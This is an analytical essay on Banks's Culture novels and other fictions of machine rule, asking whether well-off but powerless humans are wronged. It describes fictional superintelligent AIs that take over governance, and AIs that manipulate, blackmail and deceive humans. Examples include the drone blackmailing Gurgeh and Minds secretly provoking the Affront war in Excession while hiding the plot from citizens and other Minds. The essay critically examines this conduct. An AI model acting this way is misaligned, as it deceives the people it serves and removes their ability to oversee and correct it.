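# Iain M. Banks's Culture and other fictions of benevolent machine rule: are comfortable but powerless humans wronged?

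## The fictional societies and the question put to them

The Culture is an imaginary civilisation that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) described in nine novels and a collection of shorter pieces, published between 1987 and 2012. Its thirty trillion people live for centuries in great comfort, without money, compulsory work or written law. Conscious machines far cleverer than any human run the places they live in. Other writers have imagined humans in similar care, some hopefully and some with horror. Philosophers, critics and people who write about AI alignment (the problem of getting artificial intelligence to act as humans would want) use these stories to ask whether people are wronged if they have everything they need but cannot steer their own society.

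### Banks's Culture

The novels are an awkward source on how the Culture works because most of them spend little time inside it. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*, it is hard to make stories out of lives in such a comfortable society, so the plots focus on the Culture's wars and its meddling in poorer civilisations. Spufford (2013) similarly wrote in *Iain M Banks’ Universe*, an introduction for newcomers, that the utopia often had to fade into the background so that Banks could keep telling darker stories.

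The plainest description of the Culture comes from *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to Usenet on 10 August 1994. MacLeod said that Banks had asked him to post it, and Banks signed it and kept the copyright. When Jude Roberts put several of its claims to Banks by email sixteen years later, he defended them as his own (Roberts, 2014). The essay is therefore good evidence of what Banks meant, but weaker evidence of what the novels show, because only four of the ten books had appeared when he wrote it and he was not neutral. When Roberts asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "Probably too much", adding "La Culture: c'est moi". Where a novel contradicts the essay, a reader may reasonably rely on the novel.

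The people of the Culture mostly look human, but they do not come from Earth. Banks traces them to seven or eight humanoid species whose space-dwelling members formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago. Very few live on planets. Some live on ships or inside hollowed-out asteroids, but most live on larger artificial habitats, chiefly Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that orbits a star and spins roughly once a day, which provides gravity as well as day and night. A complete one has about twenty times the surface area of the Earth and room for perhaps fifty billion people.

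The Hub, at the centre of the ring, is the machine that runs the place. It handles transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications, answers questions as a library would, and directs the ships that come and go. It is often a Mind, the Culture's name for a superintelligent, conscious machine. Every starship also has a Mind, which Banks says is to the ship as a brain is to a body. Nobody on board commands it. The ship doesn't need a crew, and Banks describes the status of the humans and drones on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

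Drones are conscious machines of roughly human intelligence, usually small and floating, with their own temperaments and opinions. They are citizens just as humans are, and so are Minds. The Culture's AIs design new AIs, within broad limits, to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy their own thinking, and the Minds in the novels are generally fond of the people in their care. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull work, which is how Banks can claim that the Culture exploits nobody, human or machine.

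Contact is the section of the Culture that finds and studies other civilisations and intervenes where that seems prudent. Special Circumstances is its branch for secret operations, and its methods include blackmail and hiring mercenaries. Banks told Roberts that he invented the Culture to solve a plot problem. He had created a formidable soldier, Zakalwe, for the novel *Use of Weapons* and wanted him on the side of the good guys, so he needed a decent employer that would still use such a man for its dirty work. Contact is a tiny part of the Culture, and the average citizen seldom meets one of its ships, so readers, who meet them constantly, see a rather unrepresentative sample of Culture lives.

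An ordinary life in the Culture lasts three and a half to four centuries. People grow up at about our pace, stay in the condition of someone in their mid-twenties for about three hundred years, and then age and die. Some instead choose biological immortality, have their personality copied into a machine, or go into storage until the times look more interesting. Genetic alteration frees nearly everyone from inherited disease and lets them recover from wounds that would kill or maim us, switch off pain, and release mood-altering compounds on command from "drug glands", without side-effects or addiction. A person can change sex in about a year.

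Nobody in the Culture works for a living, and education continues until death. Manners take the place of laws, and people with bad manners stop being invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent a second killing. Banks writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, though the slap-drone looks like an exception.

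Banks admits that this plenty leaves one need unmet. People hate to feel exploited, he writes, but they also hate to feel useless, and citizens who had solved all their old problems would find merely enjoying themselves a slightly empty existence. Contact's good works outside the Culture let them feel useful indirectly.

### Williamson, Asimov and Iceman

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. Underhill, who sells robots, finds a rival on his street, the Humanoid Institute, whose perfect mechanicals exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids follow this motto so strictly that they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that they operate on the brains of people who chafe at this protection, removing the wish to rebel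 and even the memory of it.

Isaac Asimov's robots obey a similar rule, the first of his Three Laws, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, enormous computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. The World Coordinator, Stephen Byerley, consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin about small faults that ought not to occur. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists, among other faults, a Mexican canal two months behind schedule and a shortfall at the Almaden mercury mines. Calvin concludes that the Machines are now in charge and that humanity is better off for it. In Asimov's later novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots come to put humanity as a whole ahead of any single person, and one of them goes on to guide human history in secret.

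"Friendship is Optimal" (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI to run an online game set in the cartoon's world and gives it the goal of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. The AI becomes superintelligent and persuades people to accept uploading, in which a computer copy meant to carry on the person replaces their living brain. Each then lives as a pony in a world the AI has fitted to their tastes.

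### Harmed and wronged

In all of these stories people are healthy, safe and, for the most part, content, while machines make the important decisions. Some of the stories fit this description only loosely. Some of Williamson's humans are content only because of surgery, and Asimov's hardly notice that anything has changed. Readers also dispute how powerless the Culture's humans are, since they can vote. Powerless here means unable, alone or together with others, to change how one's society works or where it is heading. The question is whether people this well off but powerless have been wronged.

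Whether these humans are wronged is a different question from whether one would like to live in the Culture. Many readers would move there tomorrow, but a person can gladly accept an arrangement and still have a fair complaint about part of it. The complaint cannot be exploitation, at least in Banks, who told Roberts that nobody could go out, find someone whom the Culture oppresses or lives off, and shout "Here's your downtrodden masses!" Real rulers who answer to no one have usually also robbed or neglected the people under them, so it is hard to tell how much of the grievance is about the mistreatment and how much is about the rule. The stories remove the mistreatment, which is most of their appeal to philosophers, whatever a story can or cannot prove.

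The dispute depends on the distinction between harming someone, which means making her worse off, and wronging her, which means treating her in a way she had a claim against. A person can be wronged even if she ends up better off.

Suppose a retired teacher of sound mind keeps her savings in an account that pays almost no interest. Her nephew finds the password and, without asking, moves the money into a sensible mix of funds. He pays her bills on time and takes nothing for himself. Ten years later she has 50 percent more than she would otherwise have had. Many people would still say she has every right to be angry, because the money was hers to manage, even badly. If they are right, he has wronged her without harming her, at least financially.

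If she had asked him to do it, the same transactions would have produced the same balance and she would have had nothing to object to. Her complaint is therefore about the missing permission, not the results. If she had been suffering from advanced dementia, most people would think her claim much weaker, or would think that someone ought to have stepped in. People can also be harmed without being wronged. A café owner who loses her customers to a better café across the road is worse off, but nobody has violated any claim of hers.

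The teacher's case differs from the Culture's in ways that matter to the argument. Her nephew took over something she used to control, whereas nearly all of the Culture's citizens grew up under the Minds and never had control to lose. She could also have managed the money tolerably well herself, but no human could run an Orbital. The fictions also differ in who would be to blame. A Mind is a conscious being that makes choices, so it seems fair to blame it. Williamson's humanoids only carry out a directive, and a reader who thinks they wrong people may want to blame the inventor who wrote it.

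One simple answer is welfarism, the view that a good life is all that counts. On this view the nephew did his aunt a favour, and the only things to hold against him are the risk he ran with her money and her distress if she finds out. Judging machine rule then means adding up how long people live, how much they suffer, how much they enjoy their lives and how interesting they find them. Machine rule does not automatically pass this test. If powerlessness makes people feel useless, and that makes their lives worse, the harm has to be counted along with the four centuries of life and the drug glands.

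The other simple answer is that having a say in one's society matters as well as having a good life. Someone who holds this view can agree that people in the Culture live better than anyone on Earth ever has, and even that no available alternative is better, and still think its people have a legitimate complaint, just as the teacher may keep the gains and stay angry. Defenders of this view have more to explain than welfarists do, because they have to specify what having a say consists of, how much of a say each person is owed, and whether something else, such as the freedom to leave, could make up for the lack of it.

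Banks's remarks offer some support for both. He told Roberts that a practical utopia is a society run "for the general benefit of all", one that minimises suffering and maximises well-being, and a welfarist could accept that definition as it stands. In the 1994 essay, though, he writes that a planned economy must have the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in setting its goals, and that past planned economies never had it. He may have meant only that plans fail without such participation, or he may have thought that people have a claim to it. The essay leaves this unclear, and Banks goes on to describe the Culture as having passed beyond a planned economy altogether.

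## What power the Culture's humans have

Whether the Culture's humans are powerless depends on how much say they have over their local surroundings (the ship or Orbital they live on) and over the direction of the whole civilisation. It helps to consider the two separately, because a person can have a say over her local transport system and none over a war. A person's control over her own body and private life doesn't bear on the question, so a citizen could be perfectly free in private and still be powerless.

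### Their own lives

In private matters the Culture's humans have far more control than anyone on Earth. They make their own choices about sex, drugs and death. Banks writes that women ovulate only when they want to and, up to a certain stage, can end a pregnancy, reabsorb the foetus or pause its growth. He told Roberts that the Culture's technology is "absolutely at the command of the humans", and of the drones and Minds too, but he meant the unthinking machinery. Nobody commands the Minds, which he described elsewhere in the interview as "running the really complicated stuff".

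The exceptions mostly protect other people. If a parent mistreats a child, which includes denying the child an education, those close to the family may supervise the upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote. A would-be emperor may fly his own ship to a backward planet, but Contact will follow him and stop him from hurting anyone. Most liberals on Earth would accept rules like these.

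Privacy is harder to judge. According to Norman's doctoral thesis on the novels, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, the Minds can watch every part of every habitat at all times, for safety. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations, and The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* adds that the Minds appear to comply, "at least temporarily", but citizens have no obvious way to check. They can look up almost anything the Culture knows, but Norman quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* in which information held inside a Mind is as private as the contents of a human brain. Although this rule seems to treat humans and Minds equally, the information a Mind keeps private may include the plans for an Orbital or a war.

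Private choices can also add up to public influence. Banks argues that where changing sex is easy, more and more people will become whichever sex society treats better, until the imbalance creates pressure for equality. Similarly, if most people chose to spend their lives drugged, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality and, he hopes, improve it. This influence is real, but it resembles that of customers over a shop, who can show that they are unhappy while somebody else decides what to do about it. It also works only for complaints that show up in how people live, and opposition to a war might not.

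### Their surroundings

The Culture decides everything else by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. If the issue concerns only part of a habitat, any human or machine that can reasonably claim to be affected by the result may vote. People argue their case on the public information network, which Banks thinks is where an individual has the most influence. A Hub or some other machine usually carries out the decision and monitors it. Humans serve as liaison officers, generally by rota, and have little executive power. The Culture tries to give people power in inverse proportion to how much they want it, and Banks describes its levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short".

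In principle this favours the humans. A Hub is a citizen with one vote among billions, so it cannot outvote its residents. Its advantages are that it does the work, runs the communications and knows far more than any voter.

Humans have less say aboard starships. Banks says that a ship's "intellectual-structural cohesion" limits which votes are viable aboard it, presumably because the ship is in effect the Mind's body. As a rule, he writes, even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest adding parkland or making a detour to watch a supernova. But guests can only ask, and a ship that merely pretends to listen has already decided. Banks also jokes that humans aboard rank somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, though in context the joke is about who is needed to run the ship and doesn't imply that the Mind treats anyone badly. Far more people live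 permanently on ships than on planets, and up to a tenth of all citizens may be travelling in space at any one time.

The best evidence that humans do decide things comes from a dispute on Masaq' Orbital in the novel *Look to Windward*, which Norman recounts. A resident wanted to build a cable car system across wilderness. The Hub refused to build it, saying the area was meant to stay wild, but told him he could do it himself and gave him the manufacturing capacity and design time he needed. He found volunteers and started putting up pylons. Opponents calling themselves the Preservationeers started undoing the work.

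The Orbital then held a great many votes, some of them about who should be allowed to vote. At first only people who lived near the pylons could vote, but later ballots opened the question to anyone on the Orbital who wanted to take part. The Hub's avatar (the body through which it talks to people) remarks that "Democracy in action can be an unpretty sight". The voters eventually let the man finish, provided that he never did the same thing anywhere else.

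Norman thinks Banks is gently mocking local government, and Norman is probably right. Still, the episode shows people arguing among themselves about what their home should look like, and through that argument getting something the Hub had declined to build. They did need the Hub's cooperation. As far as the story shows, it had no veto, but the pylons could not have been built without its factories. The stakes were also low for a machine that runs a whole Orbital. The residents never voted for anything the Hub thought seriously wrong, so we don't find out what it would have done.

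### The whole civilisation

The Culture's biggest decision was to fight the Idirans, a religious and expansionist species, in the war that is the background to *Consider Phlebas*. The war lasted forty-eight years and caused 851.4 billion casualties, including machines, according to the novel's appendices as reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide.

Banks writes in the essay that ships and habitats "voted independently on the need to go to war at all". The novel suggests that ordinary people voted too, not only the machines running the ships and habitats. Even its main character, Horza, who despises the Culture and works for its enemies, the Idirans, assumes that they did. He cannot believe that they really wanted the war, "no matter how they had voted". The outvoted minority declared itself neutral, and some of it never fully rejoined the Culture.

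Horza thinks the Minds wanted the war and the humans went along with it, and that people so comfortable had no reason of their own to fight. But according to the novel's appendix, the Culture went to war to protect its peace of mind, which for humans and machines alike depended on Contact's good works. That would give the humans a motive much like the Minds'. Banks also deliberately made Horza an opponent of the Culture, and told Roberts that in this book he had bent over backwards to present the opposite point of view. The Minds could still have shaped the debate beforehand, since they are far cleverer than the voters and machines ran the network on which the voters argued.

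One human in the book influences the war by means other than voting. Fal 'Ngeestra is a Referrer, a rare kind of person whose insight is so unusual that the machines consult her on problems they find intractable. In an interlude about her, Banks explains that the Culture had long ago bet on machines over the human brain, which left its humans free for what really mattered, such as games, romance, dead languages and climbing mountains without a safety harness. Fal guesses correctly during the hunt for an enemy, but he gets away, and the guess leaves her depressed.

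Fal's influence is limited. The Minds consult her because she is useful to them, and she has no right to have her advice followed. Her gift also does nothing for the trillions of people who lack it. She doesn't sound as if she feels powerful. Her list of the kinds of contempt she sees in the galaxy, as quoted by SuperSummary, includes the contempt "we all guess the Minds must feel for us". This is only a guess, and Minds elsewhere in the series are fond of people, but the Minds do trust Fal's guesses.

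Gurgeh, the champion game-player at the centre of *The Player of Games*, puts the complaint more bluntly when he tells a drone that "the individual is obsolete" and that nobody matters any more, which is why everyone is so safe and comfortable. Norman replies that individuals do matter, since they are free to do almost anything short of murder. But that freedom is about being left alone, and Gurgeh was talking about having an effect on the world. A better reply is that one voter among billions never has much effect, in the Culture or anywhere else, and what matters is whether people can change things together.

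### Four proposals

Four proposals, ranging from a ship's parkland to a secret operation abroad, make it easier to see where that collective power stops.

| Proposal | Who can propose it | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parkland on a ship | Anyone aboard | The ship's Mind | The ship | The ship |
| Cable cars on an Orbital | Any resident | The residents who vote | Volunteers, with the Hub's factories | A majority of voters; the Hub, by withholding its factories |
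| Going to war | Any citizen | Each ship and habitat, by vote | Mainly the Minds | A majority; a minority can only stay out of it |
| Ending a secret operation abroad | Any citizen who knows about it | Voters in principle; probably Contact in practice | Special Circumstances | Special Circumstances, by keeping it secret |

The last row involves the most guesswork. Banks says that anyone may call a ballot on any issue, and he makes no exception for Contact, so a citizen who disliked the Culture's secret meddling in a foreign empire could presumably propose to end it. But she would first have to know about it, and the details might be in a Mind's private memory. She would also be opposing a specialised body that Banks calls "almost a civilisation within a civilisation" and that, Norman notes, has the best Minds and the most information. Norman thinks that in theory anyone can join Contact,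 which would be a more promising route for her than a referendum, though Special Circumstances picks its own people.

According to Banks, the need for evidence restrains these operations. He told Roberts that the Culture has to be able to prove, with statistics, that its interventions generally do good. When its interference helped to start a civil war among a species called the Chelgrians, the Culture admitted the mistake and added the case to its statistics, which made later interventions more cautious. A welfarist might trust this method more than a referendum, but it can work without any citizen having a say, so it doesn't show that the humans have power over the Culture's foreign policy.

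In the table, the right to propose is nearly universal, while machines carry out almost all decisions. This needn't be sinister, since voters on Earth also leave it to officials and contractors to build the roads they vote for. But voters on Earth can usually replace the politicians who direct those officials, and the Culture's arrangements for replacing a Hub seem less democratic. The Orbital in *Look to Windward* voted repeatedly about cable cars, but The New Atlantis mentions that when its Mind decides to destroy itself, the Mind first makes sure that a successor of its own choosing will look after the Orbital.

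### Powerless or self-governing?

Some readers think the humans have no real power. Boris the Brave, in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, calls the Minds' control "absolute" and describes the humans as "closer to pets than independent agents", deliberately kept from any real influence. The argument starts from how alike the citizens are. Nobody in the Culture seems to raise an army of clones or bring up thousands of children to share their beliefs, although the technology would allow both. Boris reasons that someone among trillions of people ought to have tried, so the Minds must be preventing it, openly or otherwise.

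That inference is weak, because the novels spend too little time in the Culture's ordinary homes for us to learn from them what trillions of people never do. Banks also offers a milder explanation for the small families: by convention, each person gives birth to one child. Boris presents the essay as a deliberate reading against the grain, and a reader who commented on it replied by pointing to the cable cars. The reply seems right to me about local matters, and the war vote also counts against the claim, unless the Minds arranged the result.

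Those who claim the opposite, that the Culture is a real democracy, have to show that it meets Banks's own standard for a planned economy, the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens. He wanted citizens to help design and carry out the plans as well as choose the goals, and even in the Culture someone still has to decide what the wealth is for.

People in the Culture can certainly take part in decisions continually, since anyone can call a vote at any time. On an Orbital, they can vote on details as small as where pylons go. Machines do most of the designing and implementing, though the cable-car builder is an exception, since he did at least put up his own pylons. It is harder to tell whether the votes are decisive, because in each of these cases the Minds either shared the majority's view or could easily accept it. A vote to disband Special Circumstances, passed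 against the Minds' strong objections, would be a much better test.

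## How the Minds manipulate people in three novels

Referendums settle only the questions put to voters, and the Minds also influence people without a vote. In *The Player of Games*, *Use of Weapons* and *Excession*, they mostly want something from one person, and they get it by hiding things from him and working on his desires. Whether that wrongs him depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

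### Persuasion, threats, lies and manipulation

Suppose Ben wants his sister Ruth to take over caring for their father. He could point out that she lives ten minutes away and works from home. That is persuasion, because she can weigh what he says and decide that it isn't enough. He could say that he will stop paying her rent unless she agrees, which would be coercion if she had nowhere else to go. He could lie and say that the care home is full. Or he could mention, every time they speak, that she was on holiday when their mother died. This is true, and he hasn't threatened anything, but he brings it up because it hurts her, and it has no bearing on who should look after their father.

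Most people would call the remark about the holiday manipulation. Manipulation here means steering someone's choice by deception, pressure or exploiting their weaknesses, without giving them reasons they could weigh. This is close to a definition the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It also covers Ben's lie, so deception and manipulation overlap. But a lie depends on a false belief, while the holiday remark works through guilt and would work just as well if Ruth knew all the facts.

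Some philosophers prefer a narrower definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article (2018, revised March 2026), sorts the main candidates into families. On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to believe something false, feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or dwell on something that hardly matters. This describes Iago well but leaves out nagging, which deceives nobody. On the pressure account, manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would be upset if he didn't. This covers nagging but not Iago. On the covert account, manipulation is influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Guilt trips are a problem for this account because their targets usually know what is going on, so some of its defenders require only that the manipulator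 hide his real intentions.

Rudinow counted either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers all these cases but leaves it unclear what they have in common. Noggle proposes that a manipulator always gets the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a mistaken belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to give in against their better judgement. He admits that his account of pressure may not convince everyone.

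Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to change what goes on in someone's mind, which matters here because the Minds seldom tamper with people's minds. In an example of Rudinow's, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to let him in. The man has changed the officer's beliefs, but with the psychiatrist he has only arranged the situation so that she has no choice. Some philosophers call both manipulation. Claudia Mills uses the word only for cases in which the manipulator changes what goes on in someone's mind, and not for all of those.

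### *The Player of Games*

Jernau Morat Gurgeh lives on Chiark Orbital and is the Culture's most celebrated game player. The review *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010) describes him as "bored to death". In an extract printed by The Bookseller, he refuses to take back the gun he has been using in a shooting game, telling the friend who offers it that "this is for children". Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, notes that he even uses his drug glands to play better, while most people use theirs for pleasure.

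Contact invites Gurgeh on a long journey but won't explain its purpose unless he agrees to go. According to Green Man Review's *Iain M. Banks’s The Player of Games*, he refuses at first. His acquaintance Mawhrin-Skel is a drone that apparently lost its place in Special Circumstances because of its unstable personality. When Gurgeh is playing a gifted young woman and has a chance at a perfect win, which nobody in the Culture has ever achieved at this game, Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat. He accepts, fails to get the perfect win anyway, and then learns that the drone has recorded the whole thing. It threatens to make the recording public unless he accepts Contact's invitation on the condition that Special Circumstances take the drone back, and he gives in.

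Gurgeh spends the two-year trip learning Azad, an immensely complicated game. The empire of the same name, in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a galaxy near our own, uses it to give out rank and office. Some twelve thousand people enter the main tournament, and the winner becomes emperor. The game favours the kind of people who are already in charge, though Azadians suppose it fairly tests a player's whole outlook on life. Gurgeh enters with a drone named Flere-Imsaho, as a foreigner whom nobody takes seriously. Azadians are brutal, and one opponent gets him to accept castration as the loser's forfeit. He keeps winning until he faces the Emperor, Nicosar, in the last game.

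Gurgeh doesn't know one reason Emperor Nicosar has to be frightened. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Special Circumstances had the drone Flere-Imsaho tell Nicosar that Gurgeh was playing as the Culture's representative, and that the Culture would invade if Gurgeh won. When defeat looks certain, Nicosar's men let a wildfire reach the castle where the two are playing, and Nicosar tries to kill Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, which kills Nicosar instead, and afterwards the drone won't say whether it meant to. The empire then falls apart without further action by the Culture.

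Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh that this was the purpose of his journey, and Gurgeh goes home "knowing he's been thoroughly manipulated" (Kirkus Reviews, 2010). But he never learns that Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed him and apparently wanted its old job back, had been working for Special Circumstances the whole time. The last sentences of the novel reveal that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, which had also been Mawhrin-Skel.

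The plan to recruit Gurgeh used two of his wishes. He wanted a game worth playing, which Contact could honestly offer him, and a win that nobody else had managed, which the drone Mawhrin-Skel used to trap him. He was at fault for agreeing to cheat, but Mawhrin-Skel picked the temptation to suit him. The episode fits Noggle's account of manipulation closely, since Gurgeh did something he knew was beneath him.

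If Gurgeh had refused, nobody in the Culture would have fined him or locked him up for cheating, and he could have ended the threat by confessing. But manners serve the purpose of law there, and a famous player known for cheating would have lost most of what he lived for. Some philosophers count a threat as coercion only if no reasonable person could be expected to resist it. By that standard, the blackmail probably fell just short of coercion, but he would still have grounds for complaint.

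Once Gurgeh was in the empire, the Minds hardly needed to pressure him, because he wanted to play as well as he could and they needed him to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is objectionable precisely because the manipulator uses the other person's reasoning, instead of switching it off, for a purpose that isn't that person's own. Gurgeh did the most brilliant thinking of his life for a plan nobody had told him about.

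Gurgeh comes home alive, though several people have tried to kill him, and he is presumably less bored. On a generous reading, the Minds arranged the trip to cure his boredom, and toppling a cruel empire was a bonus. Nothing in the story rules this out, but it does little to excuse them. They would then have interfered with his choice against his will, for his own good, and would have to defend that paternalism as well as the blackmail.

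### *Use of Weapons*

Cheradenine Zakalwe, the soldier in *Use of Weapons* (1990), knows far more about what he has agreed to. He comes from outside the Culture, and Special Circumstances hires him to fight wars on other people's planets, and sometimes to run them. Half of the book moves forward in time, and half moves backwards through his earlier campaigns. In the forward half, his handler, Diziet Sma, has to track him down because he has slipped away from Special Circumstances. She wants him to bring a retired politician, Tsoldrin Beychae, back into public life to prevent a war.

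So Zakalwe can refuse, and he has already quit once. In return for his work he asks for money, treatment that keeps his body young, and the whereabouts of Livueta, the woman he calls his sister.

An offer isn't manipulative simply because the other person badly wants what is offered, or every good salary would be. Money and youth are ordinary rewards for work, but Livueta's whereabouts are not. Suppose an employer found out where a worker's missing daughter was living, and would tell him only after another year of night shifts. The worker could refuse, and the employer would have told no lies, but most people would still think the employer was exploiting his misery. Special Circumstances could have given Zakalwe the address for nothing, but gave it to him only in return for his work, knowing how much it meant to him.

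Livueta may have the better complaint. She wants nothing to do with him, and as far as the novel shows, nobody asks her whether Special Circumstances may trade her whereabouts for his work.

It is less clear how far Zakalwe understands his wars. He knows that he works for the Culture and that it wants its neighbours to do less killing in the long run. But he doesn't see the forecasts that connect any particular war to that aim, and he couldn't check them if he did. He also has to allow for the possibility that the Culture would be better served if his side lost. Mercenaries have always worked in some ignorance of this kind, but few have had employers who could foresee so much more than they could.

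The biggest deception in the book is by the man Sma knows as Cheradenine Zakalwe, who is really Elethiomel. He grew up in the same house as the Zakalwe children, fought the real Cheradenine in a civil war, killed Livueta's sister Darckense and had a chair made from her bones. Cheradenine killed himself after he saw it. Sma learns this only at the end, from Livueta. When Sma offered Elethiomel the bargain, she thought he missed his sister, and did not understand that it worked because he was a murderer who wanted to be forgiven.

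Livueta doesn't forgive him. He collapses in front of her, and Sma's drone has to operate on his brain to save him. It isn't obvious that he would have been better off without the Culture, which had once rebuilt him after somebody cut off his head. He goes on suffering, but mainly because of what he did before Special Circumstances met him.

### *Excession*

The Minds behave worst in *Excession* (1996), where they are the main characters. Banks compared some of them to barbarian kings who have heard there is gold in the hills. They are tempted by the Excession, a perfect black sphere that turns up at the edge of Culture space and seems to be older than the universe. Every attempt to examine it fails. A few Minds loosely connected to Special Circumstances, who call themselves the Interesting Times Gang, take charge of the response.

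Some of this gang are also running their own plot. They believe they have a duty to stop the Affront, an expanding species that is systematically cruel to the peoples it rules and to its own females and younger males. So they arrange for the Affront to steal a store of mothballed Culture warships, with the help of a Culture ship that lies to the ships kept there. The Affront use the stolen fleet to lay claim to the Excession, which gives the Culture an excuse for war. The plotters exploit the greed and violence the Affront already have by making the theft look easy.

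One Culture citizen, Gestra Ishmethit, lives at the ship store. He finds company painful and took the post to be alone. The Affronters kill him when they capture the store. He hadn't agreed to the plan and didn't know it existed.

Everybody else in the Culture was deceived as well. The citizens had voted on the war against the Idirans, which is the best evidence that they have a say in the largest decisions. But in any vote on fighting the Affront, they would have been responding to an outrage that some of their own Minds had set up. Even if the vote had been conducted fairly, we would have learned very little from it about what the citizens wanted. It was luck that the war ended quickly, after the Excession vanished.

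Byr Genar-Hofoen, the Culture's envoy to the Affront, gets caught up in a smaller scheme. The gang wants the help of the *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship that has officially left the Culture and has secretly been building eighty thousand warships. The ship will cooperate only if Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to see Dajeil, a former lover who lives there almost alone. Forty years earlier they had changed sex in turn, so that each was pregnant by the other. He was unfaithful, and she attacked him and killed the child he was carrying. She has kept her own pregnancy suspended ever since. The ship hopes to reconcile them.

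Special Circumstances doesn't tell him this when it recruits him. It tells him the job is to talk to the stored personality of a long-dead captain who once came across a similar object. As his reward he wants the body of an Affronter, because he likes the Affront better than his own people. Meanwhile, some other Minds who want to keep him away from the ship send a young woman whom they have altered to look like Dajeil to intercept him.

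Genar-Hofoen could have refused the job, and *Excession* gives no reason to think that anyone would have punished him. He comes out of it rather well. He gets his new body as a reward and goes back to the Affront, and Dajeil decides to have her baby and stay with the ship. But he agreed to a different errand from the real one, and he might well have refused if Special Circumstances had told him that the purpose was for him to meet Dajeil.

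### The taboo on reading minds

The Minds doing this scheming could look directly into a human brain, but nearly all of them refuse to do so without permission. No written law forbids it, but it is about the strongest taboo the Minds have. The ship *Grey Area* ignores the taboo. It seeks out people who took part in genocides and searches their memories for evidence, and in one case it makes an old man dream what his victims went through. Other ships call it "Meatfucker" and avoid it.

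The Culture's taboo against reading minds keeps thoughts private, but it does little to prevent manipulation. Reading someone's mind differs from manipulating him because it may not change what he chooses. Knowing all his thoughts would show a manipulator how to tempt him, but none of the plots in these novels depended on it. The Minds worked out what would tempt Gurgeh and what would break Nicosar, apparently without reading the mind of either.

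The taboo on reading minds also isn't enforced in any ordinary sense. A human who commits a murder is followed by a slap-drone for life, but the other Minds only give the *Grey Area* a rude nickname. They don't stop it, and they use it to carry Genar-Hofoen to the *Sleeper Service*. They may be reluctant to fight one of their own, or they may feel that mass murderers don't deserve much protection. The novel allows either reading.

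### What can the Minds say for themselves?

The Minds' best defence is that they save lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Hardly anyone would condemn him, and most philosophers conclude that other considerations can outweigh whatever is wrong with manipulation. Many of them think there is still a moral reason against it, so the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work.

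In Gurgeh's case the Minds probably had an honest alternative, which was for Contact to tell him what the empire did to people and ask him again. They may have had a good reason to hide the purpose of the trip, because he might not have played so well if he had known that winning would bring down the empire. That doesn't excuse the blackmail, which took place before he knew anything about Azad.

The plot against the Affront in *Excession* raises a different problem, because the plotters hid it from the citizens and from most other Minds. The Culture is supposed to back its meddling with statistics, and Banks told Roberts that merely claiming to do good was never enough. But that proof doesn't mean much unless someone other than those interfering can examine it, and nobody else could check whether the war the plotters wanted would save more lives than it took. This should worry even someone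 who cares only about how well people's lives go.

A second defence is that the people involved had agreed. Zakalwe and Genar-Hofoen took jobs for pay they had asked for. People can also agree not to be told everything, as they do when they join a mystery tour or a drug trial with a placebo. Zakalwe seems to have accepted something like this, and he had been in the business long enough to know what it involved. Genar-Hofoen accepted the risks of a secret mission, but it is hard to see how that includes being lied to about what the mission was. Gurgeh knew that Contact was holding something back, but his agreement counts for little because the other side got it by blackmail. Doctors and philosophers of medicine widely hold that a manipulated patient hasn't validly consented.

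The novels show the Minds individually manipulating only a handful of the Culture's thirty trillion citizens, though the plot against the Affront affected everyone. The small number doesn't lessen the wrong done to Gurgeh. We also don't know how rare such manipulation is. Gurgeh never learned who had blackmailed him, and would have blamed a drone with a grudge against its old employers. If the Minds are good at hiding what they do, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that they seldom do it.

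Finally, Banks needed plots, and a contented games player who stayed at home wouldn't have given him much of one. When Roberts asked why he wrote about people with terrible pasts, such as Zakalwe, Banks said that trauma gave him an excuse to make his characters do extreme things. Three thrillers are therefore weak evidence that Minds routinely scheme. But the need for a plot doesn't explain the ending of *The Player of Games*. By the last page the Emperor is dead and Gurgeh is home, so Banks didn't need to reveal that the blackmailer and the faithful companion were the same drone. He chose to tell the reader this, though Gurgeh never finds out, and it makes the Culture look worse.

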